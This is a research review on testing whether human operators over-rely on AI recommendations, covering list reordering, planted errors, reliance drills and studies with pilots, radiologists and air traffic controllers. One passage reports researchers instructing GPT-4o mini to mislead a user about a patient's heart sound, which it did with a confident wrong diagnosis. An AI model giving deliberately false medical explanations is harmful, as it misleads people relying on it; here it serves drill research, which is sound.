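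Hashemi and colleagues compared the models with people using data from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which participants chose which of 48 unfamiliar songs to listen to and download. One group saw the songs in a single random list with no sign of their popularity. These people favoured the early rows much more strongly than most of the AI models did. The models picked almost evenly from the whole list, except for two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, which modestly favoured the top. The researchers chart the human effect but do not give a single number for its size.

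The researchers suggest that people lacked the mental resources to go through all 48 songs. This is plausible, and it suggests effort mattered more than trust, because the list wasn't ranked. The comparison with AI is less close, because the people listened to music and stopped when they liked, after three or four songs on average, while the agents read text and had to pick exactly four. People may also be more likely to stop early with 48 songs than with five remedial actions.

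AI agents generally followed the recommendation counts more than people did, so they were not more independent overall. Because position did not affect their choices, they would make poor stand-ins for operators. An organisation that tested its reordered lists on AI agents first, to save its operators' time, could find no position effect and wrongly conclude that the order was harmless.

Hashemi and colleagues also could not separate the effect of a song's popularity from that of its position in one condition, because the most recommended songs came first. They propose reversing the list so that it runs from least to most popular. Agents who followed popularity would then choose from the bottom, while agents who favoured early rows would choose from the top.

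### No such experiment with professionals

No published experiment appears to have secretly reordered an AI system's ranked recommendations and compared what professionals chose. This is the main gap in the evidence. The search and hotel experiments changed the order only for students and customers, and none of the grid evaluations described earlier reported changing the order.

The method itself allows such a test, since the Cornell researchers needed only a program that rearranged the results before they appeared on screen. Too few people are available to test, as with the eight users of GridOptions, but several organisations that use the same tool could pool their results.

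### From searchers to trained operators

Some of these findings should hold in a control room. People looked longer at lists in an odd order, which supports the earlier concern that operators may read reordered lists more carefully than usual. Judging by the German viewing times, swapping the first two options should distort their behaviour less. Guan and Cutrell's results also support the earlier caution about eye tracking, since many people looked at the best result and still did not choose it.

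The reordering may be harder to hide from grid operators than it was from students using a search engine. Search results have no visible scores, and the students had no reason to expect a particular result at the top. A grid operator sees a predicted load beside every action and may know from experience which action the assistant would normally put first.

The size of the effect is even less likely to transfer, because clicking a search result doesn't commit the user to anything, while confirming a switching action changes the grid. The German students with reversed lists opened about two results per task and could go back after each one. A click is more like opening an action's simulation, and the hotel data suggest that position can matter a good deal at that stage without affecting the final choice. This is reassuring only for operators who open simulations, because one who confirms the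 first row straight away has no later stage at which to correct the effect.

Each row in a good decision tool also contains more evidence than a search result, which shows only a little of what is on the page. Guan and Cutrell's study gives some idea of how much this matters, because people could recognise the right website from the list more easily than the right source of information. When the best result was in row 4, about 54% of the people who looked at it clicked it if they wanted a website, compared with 19% if they wanted information. An operator who can read "86%" and "95%" side by side should be harder to mislead than people doing either kind of search.

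Expertise could make controllers either more or less likely to trust the first row. A controller who knows that the breaker at substation A sticks has grounds the students lacked for rejecting the first row. But a controller who has seen the assistant get it right for three years also has better grounds for trusting the first row than a student has for trusting Google with an unfamiliar question. Time pressure probably makes controllers more likely to choose the first row, and none of these experiments reproduced an overload that had to be resolved within minutes. When the worst-ranked result was placed at the top, it received 41% of first clicks in Dublin and at most 10% in Germany, and neither figure is a sound estimate for a control room.

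## What do tests with deliberately wrong recommendations add?

Reordering a list tests whether position drives the choice, but it shows little about whether operators catch bad advice. To test that, the organisers can plant a deliberately wrong recommendation and see whether the operator notices.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The sticking circuit breaker at substation A would make a good planted error. The organisers put the technician's report in a maintenance log that operators can open, but don't give it to the assistant, which still ranks the action at A first with a predicted load of 86%. This table shows how operators with four different habits would perform.

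| Habit | Reordered lists | Planted error at A |
|---|---|---|
| Compares all the rows and checks the maintenance log | No position effect | Catches it |
| Compares all the rows but never opens the log | No position effect | Misses it |
| Takes the first row unless the log shows a fault there | Strong position effect | Catches it |
| Confirms the first row without checking anything | Strong position effect | Misses it |

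An operator who compares the rows but never opens the log will choose A wherever it appears. This looks like careful work in the reordering test, but with A the breaker may not open when it has to. An operator who checks only the first row against the log will avoid that mistake but order an unnecessary 80 MW redispatch if the organisers reverse the list. Training people to read the whole list would help only the second operator.

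The result also depends on the kind of error. If the organisers put a "recommended" label on the action at C, which leaves the line at 95%, operators can catch the error by comparing the loads on the screen, but to catch the breaker problem they have to look elsewhere. If they have no way to learn about the breaker, confirming A is a reasonable decision and the test doesn't measure over-reliance.

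### Pilots and a crowded airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave professional pilots a system with a gap much like the missing breaker report. The 32 pilots, from four German airlines, flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to choose another airport when something went wrong. A tablet beside the simulator listed the airports within reach, with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

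- Baseline showed the table without any help from AI.
- Recommendations sorted the table by the AI's score and marked up to three airports once an emergency began.
- Continuous Support recommended nothing, but highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight.
- Recommendations + Continuous Support gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Every pilot first handled an engine failure, for which the system gave good advice, to give them some reason to trust it. In the last of the three scenarios, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before they were due to land. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also head for Hanover, and the system had no traffic data. In the real closure that this scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up.

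The researchers had told the participating pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. Four other pilots had brought up the traffic unprompted when they discussed the scenario beforehand, so it was fair to expect the participants to think of it.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
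| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous Support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations + Continuous Support | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the difference between Recommendations and Baseline was statistically significant (six pilots against one, p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). If one of those six pilots had chosen another airport, the p-value would have been 0.06. The groups are too small to rank the three AI versions, since chance would produce a gap as large as six to three about 16% of the time.

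Two Baseline pilots and one Continuous Support pilot avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, so they passed the test without showing they had noticed the problem. If we count only the pilots who mentioned traffic, Baseline's lead over Recommendations shrinks to five against two, which could easily be chance. That count may be too strict, because the three pilots had settled on Berlin without discussing Hanover in depth. Organisers who plant an error should therefore ask operators why they rejected the recommendation, as well as recording that they did.

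All eight pilots with Recommendations considered some airports without regard to their order in the table, for example by looking for familiar names or asking what the airline preferred. Six still chose Hanover, so position alone does not explain the result, and these pilots might well have passed a reordering test. They also weren't short of time, because this scenario was not urgent. However, the researchers told pilots who asked that the airline would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, which gave those pilots another reason to choose Hanover.

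The Continuous Support pilots saw no recommendation, yet half of them chose Hanover. The system had highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several other airports, including Berlin. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them, but many pilots who saw the highlights found them hard to ignore, even though they thought the runways were fine. A test could therefore plant a misleading colour instead of a wrong recommendation.

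The second scenario shows why a test needs a group that works without the advice. A passenger had a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist, because those in the earlier discussion had preferred to stay in Europe. All 24 pilots with an AI version chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight Baseline pilots, who had no recommendation, because it was about ten minutes closer than the alternative. Without the Baseline group, the result could have been mistaken for blind obedience.

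### Radiologists and false suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

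| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large falls overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions. The gap therefore also includes the help they got from right ones. A similar pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), found 78% accuracy with right suggestions and 28% with wrong ones. When its radiologists did not consult the AI, they were right 61% of the time. Compared with that baseline, right suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 33. This comparison is still rough, since an AI system may go wrong on mammograms that people also find hard.

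In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme judged the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it was wrong in 28 of them. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but their median detection rate for cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with it.

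The tool's false alarms had a different effect. On healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from a radiology news site, the tool had marked three areas of a healthy mammogram but given them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, and only two did with it. Low scores like these may have reassured readers.

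A missed cancer corresponds to a ranked list that leaves out the best action. An operator could compare all five rows carefully and still choose a poor action, and reordering the rows would not reveal the problem because the best action isn't among them. The organisers can test for this by removing the best action from a few lists and checking whether operators enter it themselves.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked at 0.44 points per second when the tool had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without the tool. This drop was small compared with the drop in detection. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them, much as people in the search experiments looked at the best result but did not click it.

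Experience may protect against some errors more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without AI findings that included false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with its false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 under both conditions. The numbers are small, but together with the mammography results they are a reason to test false alarms and omissions separately, even with an organisation's most senior staff.

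Planted errors can also help explain why people accept bad advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. In the last three sessions, 12 of the AI results were deliberately wrong. For one condition, the radiologists were told that the AI results would not be saved. A grid operator could tell its controllers the same thing in a dry run. If they reject more wrong advice when they believe it won't be saved, some of them were probably accepting it to avoid blame.

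### Rejecting good advice

A planted-error test also has to count how many sound recommendations operators reject, since anyone who rejected everything would catch every error.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured both kinds of mistake while comparing recommendations with evidence alone. They asked 302 members of the public to classify the prices of 12 houses as low, medium or high. They chose the houses so that an AI model's price predictions were wrong for six of them. One group saw each prediction with the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without the prediction.

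The evidence consisted of a weight for each feature of the house, such as its age or location:

weight = log(share of houses at this price with the feature / share of other houses with it)

If 40% of high-priced houses and 10% of the others had excellent construction (invented figures), excellent construction would have a weight of ln 4, or about 1.39, for a high price. A positive weight supports predicting a high price, and a negative weight counts against it.

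The last column of the table is Lee's reliance slope, calculated here from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Reliance slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8 points |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 22 points |

The researchers tested two ways of hiding the AI's prediction. People who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction matched fewer wrong predictions and fewer right ones, by similar amounts, so they became more independent without getting better at telling good predictions from bad. People who saw the evidence for all three prices matched far fewer wrong predictions and only slightly fewer right ones. The two methods would have looked equally good if the researchers had counted only over-reliance. The second result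 gives some support to tools like GridOptions that show the case for and against several options, although the participants weren't experts and the AI was wrong half the time.

For the two groups who saw no prediction, "over-reliance" means that their answer matched a wrong prediction they couldn't see, which would happen a third of the time if they guessed at random. Sometimes the evidence itself was misleading. In a follow-up in which people explained their answers, all the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price, so everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the right answer was high. It would be as unfair to blame them as to blame an operator who had no way to learn about the breaker.

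Air traffic controllers have rejected their own solutions when they believed the solutions came from automation. In *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland first dealt with simulated aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. A few weeks later they handled the same traffic again, rotated and with new names so that they wouldn't recognise it. This time they received workable advice that they believed was automated. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions, and half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently.

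The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They rejected their own in 64 of 256 cases, although the project's web page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61. After the experiment, the controllers said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

Those rejections may have occurred because people solve the same problem differently on different days, rather than because they are prejudiced against machines. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) had 14 Swedish controllers solve one conflict four times without advice. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of the researchers' definitions, and the other four did not. The researchers concluded that this kind of variation could have caused the earlier rejections.

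The five experienced controllers in the Swedish study also accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whether or not it resembled their own solutions. Two participants reported accepting advice they did not agree with. None of the advice was wrong, so the study can't show whether these controllers would have accepted a dangerous error. Planted errors can expose this habit of accepting advice without agreeing with it.

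Controllers at Shannon also accepted more of the advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate it under time pressure. This is another reason to rehearse under realistic pressure.

### How many errors to plant

The mammography studies included far more wrong recommendations than a good assistant would make. This produces plenty of data, but it may also change how people treat the advice.

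In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. For each new diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants therefore did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them.

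| Errors people saw | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less to use the tool, but their bids fell by only six cents, while the calculated value of using it fell by 20. That value is an upper estimate, because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and might have done it badly. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The study measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether they would catch its mistakes, but it does show that errors people know about change how willing they are to rely on a tool.

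People's beliefs about a system's quality can also change how carefully they check its output. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs. Recruiters who knew that their AI was about 75% accurate did better than those who knew that theirs was about 85% accurate, apparently because they were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. Operators who catch several planted errors in one morning may likewise become more alert, and their later results would then overstate how well they normally perform.

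In a dry run with 20 cases, planting only one or two errors near the end would do less to make operators suspicious, but it would give a very rough estimate. If ten operators face two errors each and miss eight of the 20 errors, the miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64% before allowing for individual habits. The organisers can shuffle every list in a session but can plant errors in only a few, so a planted-error test will almost always be less precise than a reordering test of the same length.

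### Reliance drills

Researchers ran all these experiments to learn about people in general. The reliance drill, proposed by Hunter and colleagues, is meant for an organisation that wants to test its own staff regularly. They compare it to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. A drill has five steps:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. The mistake should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. If the organisation can't say how bad an error must be before the advice does more harm than good, it can use a range, from slight errors to glaring ones.
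2. Assess the risk. Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic, and drills in a training environment are the safest.
3. Run the drill. Anyone who accepts the faulty advice is stopped before it causes harm and marked as possibly over-reliant.
4. Look for harm, both from the faulty advice and from the drill itself.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to add safeguards or stop using the AI.

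A language model can produce the deliberate mistakes. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user about a patient with an unusual heart sound, and it confidently explained the wrong diagnosis. Someone should still check each mistake before using it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, the researchers made errors that could plausibly come from a misread task, inspected the AI's output by hand and showed everyone the same version. Three tasks contained one error each, and two contained none.

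The most serious objection Hunter and colleagues discuss is that false advice could hurt someone. In their example of doctors who send AI-drafted emails to patients, the software would block the faulty email, and doctors could suspend the drills in an emergency. They rule out live drills for nuclear command and control. They accept that a training environment is less realistic, and they suggest giving military operators long sessions that require sustained attention.

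Drills could also make staff anxious, since anyone might be tricked at any moment. Hunter and colleagues propose monitoring morale and explaining the drill's purpose afterwards, which would detect the problem but might not prevent it. Some people may become too suspicious and reject good advice, and others may switch to AI tools the organisation doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues again rely on the debrief, where staff would hear that the AI can catch things they would miss and that outside tools may be unreliable or insecure. Counting rejected good recommendations, as Le and colleagues did, would show whether the debrief had worked.

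Their definition of over-reliance requires that the person would have done better alone, but a drill doesn't show this, and they leave the problem unresolved. The two-session design from the mammography and air traffic studies could address it. The organisers could collect each operator's unaided decisions a few weeks before the drill, then give wrong recommendations only on cases the operator had got right. They should leave some cases without advice in both sessions, because operators will change a few of their answers even without it.

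Rare drills also provide little information about individuals. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a mistake in perhaps one email in a thousand. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would face about five drills a year. If the doctor missed two of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Two misses would be reason enough to talk to the doctor about checking emails, but a poor basis for requiring a course. Results for a whole hospital would be much more informative.

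No organisation appears to have published the results of a reliance drill. The medical and military examples are hypothetical, and Hunter and colleagues only outline a trial to find out whether drills work. In the trial, at least 150 medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult questions. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two questions with planted errors, followed by feedback on how they had handled them. If the third group then relied less on wrong advice without doing worse overall, the drill would have helped. Hunter and colleagues also suggest an optional fourth group that would meet the planted errors but get no feedback. An organisation would want to include this group to tell whether the feedback made any difference.

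## Which kinds of over-reliance do these tests miss or misread?

An operator who always takes the first row of a shuffled list fails a reordering test, but may simply be making sensible use of limited time. Drills with planted errors can miss over-reliance, since an operator who catches every error in a drill may still follow the same bad advice on shift because rejecting it there could lead to an inquiry.

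### When taking the first row makes sense

In live work, the AI lists its top-ranked option first, so an option's position is evidence of its quality. When a test secretly shuffles the list, position no longer indicates quality, so operators who favor the first option look careless, even though this habit serves them well in live work.

Whether the habit is sensible depends on how long checking takes and how much extra work it prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that comparing the rows and opening the maintenance log takes four minutes and exposes a wrong recommendation 80% of the time, and that a wrong action nobody catches creates 400 minutes of extra work.

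| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Work that checking saves, on average | Time spent checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 6.4 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| 1% | 3.2 minutes | 4 minutes | No |

Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%, since 4/(0.8 × 400) = 0.0125. If a wrong action could black out a town and take up 40,000 minutes of work, the operator should check even if only one recommendation in 5,000 is wrong.

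In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a version in which people also decide how long to check. In the example, a worker reviews drafts written by AI. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing the error takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later. If a share q of drafts are wrong, the first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about q/κ and saves c − R minutes when it does. Checking therefore saves time overall only if q is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%.

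Above that rate, a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the worker should check each one for about 12 minutes and will miss 8.5% of the wrong ones. If only 2% are wrong, the worker should check for about four minutes and will miss 42% of them. Both workers check for the right length of time, but the one with the better AI accepts about five times as large a share of the wrong drafts. An organisation therefore shouldn't use that share to compare over-reliance between systems with different error rates.

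*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, following the system is the better strategy even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. A test that defines over-reliance as following a wrong recommendation grades by outcome, so it counts unlucky decisions along with careless ones.

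But what an operator should expect also depends on the case. Fok gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A report of a sticking breaker is a similar warning, and an operator should take it into account even if the assistant has a good record.

The operator also needs evidence that the record is good. In Lijo's example, it takes 352 checked drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. An operator who handled one list per working day would need more than a year to check that many. Underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the worker believes that only 1% are, the loss averages 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with seven minutes for someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold.

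To tell sensible reliance from over-reliance, organisers can test operators on both routine overloads and cases with high stakes or a visible warning sign. An operator who takes the first row in routine cases is using time well if they read every row after a storm, but has a habit worth correcting if they take the first row then too.

### Sensible for the operator, costly for the organisation

An operator may also have good personal reasons to follow advice that the organisation would want them to reject. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts AI advice whenever

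chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose a grid controller working alone would be right 80% of the time, the assistant is right 75% of the time, and the effort of working out a plan is equivalent to a tenth of the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. The controller will accept advice that is right at least 70% of the time, and so will follow an assistant less accurate than they are. They do this without misjudging anything, because the organisation has made careful work unrewarding.

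Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own from 16 categories.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for every image solved alone | 13.0% | 63.2% |
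| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The fall in acceptance is large and convincing. The differences in accuracy, about 0.1 standard deviations between groups of 60 people, could easily be due to chance, although Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant.

Some participants chose to solve an image alone and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Several described doing this, though matching answers alone don't prove it, since people can honestly agree with the AI. A dry run could have the same problem. If an organisation rewards operators for opening the other rows, they will open them whether or not they compare anything.

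### When two options are almost equally good

Counting how often operators take the first row treats a harmless choice between nearly equal options the same as a serious mistake, so the organisers should also add up the losses from those choices.

Two operators can have the same position effect even when one's mistakes cost almost 17 times as much as the other's. Suppose each takes the first row in 10 of 20 shuffled lists when a better action is further down. The first operator's mistakes are all near-ties that cost about €100 each, or about €1,000 in total. The second operator's are eight near-ties and two unnecessary 80 MW redispatches. At €100 per megawatt-hour, each hour-long redispatch costs €8,000, so the second operator's total is about €16,800.

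Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which neither the person nor the AI has any useful information. Every level of reliance from 0% to 100% then produces equally poor results, so an operator's distance from the "right" level is meaningless.

Reporting cost alone would hide the first operator's habit, which might do real damage with a different set of lists, so it is better to report the position effect as well. With only 20 lists, one high-cost choice can also make up most of the total.

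People may disagree about how much harm a wrong action does, especially if it could cause a blackout. Lijo suggests reporting the level of harm at which the conclusion changes. If skipping the other rows saves three minutes per decision and leads to two more wrong actions per 100 decisions, the habit is worthwhile only if a wrong action does less harm than losing 150 minutes (3/0.02). Managers who are sure the harm is greater than that can then agree that the habit is harmful without agreeing on an exact figure.

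### When the best option isn't on the list

Reordering can't reveal that the best action is missing from the list, as when the mammography tool missed cancers. An incomplete list may also narrow what people consider.

In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) had 22 doctors in Japan read 16 written cases and give up to three likely diagnoses for each within two minutes. Half of the doctors also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, which lacked the correct one in eight cases. In those eight cases, 56% of the diagnoses given by doctors with the list were on it.

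That figure exaggerates the list's influence, because doctors would have thought of many of the diagnoses anyway. The figure was only about 15 percentage points lower among doctors who never saw the list. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, the main report of the same trial, gives the share of cases in which doctors found the correct diagnosis.

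| Correct diagnosis | Doctors with the AI's list | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the pattern fits a list that helped doctors when it was complete and misled them when it wasn't. Across all 16 cases the two effects nearly cancelled out, at 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without. The right-hand column also shows that the cases the AI missed were harder even for doctors without the list. Without that comparison, the fall from 84.1% to 30.7% would have looked like the effect of a bad list.

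Suggestions can also discourage experts from marking items that were not suggested. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked clinical concepts in text, and some of the experts worked with suggestions already filled in. Of the concepts with no suggestion, the median expert in this group marked 58%, compared with 74% for the median expert who worked without suggestions. In exit surveys, the experts with suggestions had the opposite impression of their own behaviour, so an interview after a dry run would probably not reveal the problem.

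The problem is older than AI. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, including a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the reasons, people hardly noticed, though they should have judged "all other problems" to be much more likely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, but still not enough.

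The earlier test, in which the organisers remove the best action from a few lists, also needs some operators who work on the same cases without a list. Suppose five of 20 operators who see the incomplete list enter the missing action themselves. If 12 of 20 find it without a list, the incomplete list is stopping some operators from finding it. If only five of 20 find it without a list, most operators miss it because the case is hard.

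The organisers can run a simpler check based on the fault-tree experiment. They can show some operators all five actions and others the list without A and B, then ask both groups how likely it is that a better action exists outside the list. Similar answers from both groups would suggest that operators treat whatever list is on the screen as complete.

### Why operators comply

A log can show that an operator confirmed a bad recommendation, but not whether they believed it was right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people who follow advice partly because a mistake is worse for them if they made it against the recommendation. It may be worse because of an audit, a complaint or regret.

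In the model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action. For the overloaded line, redispatch could be the safe action and switching the risky one. Let *a* be the cost of redispatch when switching would have worked, and *b* the cost of switching when it fails. An operator who cares only about these costs should switch if the chance of failure is no more than

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the limit is 20%. Now suppose the assistant recommends switching, and an operator who redispatches unnecessarily against this advice bears a personal cost *d*, such as having to explain the expense to a manager. The limit rises to

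(*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*)

With *d* = 3, the limit is 50%. An operator who has read about the sticking breaker might take the assistant's advice into account, put the chance of failure at 40%, and still switch. Switching then has an expected cost to the organisation of 1.6 (0.4 × 4), compared with 0.6 for redispatch. If the assistant recommends redispatch instead, an extra cost *e* when switching fails lowers the limit to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *e*), so the operator becomes too cautious.

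McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as these personal costs rise, people follow the advice at least as often and the organisation's expected losses never fall. In some situations, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. The effect disappears if operators are certain of the right action, because they then have no mistake to fear. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system withhold recommendations in some borderline cases, so that people are free to use what they know.

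A dry run can miss this motive because operators won't face an inquiry over what they do in a rehearsal. The organisers can look for it by asking operators to estimate the chance of failure when they choose an action. An operator who says 40% and still switches may be worried about deviating. But people may adjust their estimates to justify their choices, so it also helps to use the earlier check, in which some operators are told that the results won't be saved.

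Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make a different distinction, between "weak" automation bias, where people never look at the evidence against a recommendation, and "strong" automation bias, where they look at it and follow the recommendation anyway. Neither category includes people who comply because they fear a penalty, such as doctors who hesitate to prescribe against a drug-monitoring system because it might flag them as overprescribers.

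These three operators all confirm the action at A although the maintenance log contains the breaker report.

| What the operator does | Kind of compliance | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens the log | Weak automation bias | No record of the log being open |
| Reads the report but trusts the assistant more | Strong automation bias | Log opened, low estimate of failure |
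| Reads the report, expects a failure and wants to avoid blame | Response to a penalty | Log opened, high estimate of failure |

The number of errors would be the same for all three. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist shut down a healthy engine on its faulty advice, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Those percentages alone don't show how many of the pilots had looked at the instruments that contradicted the advice.

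Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong bias involves 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own judgement with the AI's. This made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 cases, or 7% of all assisted estimates, as automation bias.

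An expert who is unsure may reasonably defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. That is a fair definition, but it doesn't settle whether the experts trusted the system too much in the 38 cases. They did much the same thing in the other 29, and the two groups differ only in the result.

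Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer accepts the rating despite knowing the AI's training data include few such people. To test for strong bias, the organisers should therefore plant errors in the kinds of cases that operators already know the assistant handles badly.

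### Same accuracy, less evidence

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. Suppose an operator judges 100 proposed actions, half of them sound. At first the operator approves 40 sound actions and 10 faulty ones. After a year with the assistant, the operator approves 45 sound ones and 15 faulty ones. Both times, 80 of the 100 judgements are right, even though the operator now approves 50% more faulty actions. Lee's reliance slope also stays at 60 points, because the approval rates for sound and faulty actions both rise by ten points.

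Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures this change with a number called the criterion:

c = −½ [Z(share of sound actions approved) + Z(share of faulty actions approved)]

Z converts a share into standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A lower criterion means the person says yes on less evidence. Here the criterion falls from 0 to −0.38.

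Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind among 290 people in the UK. Each person judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help. Three groups saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the tools but no recommendation.

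Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with people who had no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the tools as well. Without a recommendation, the tools lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. This is reasonable evidence that recommendations made people readier to say yes, but weaker evidence that the tools alone avoid the problem, because the difference between 0.19 and 0.09 is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.06.

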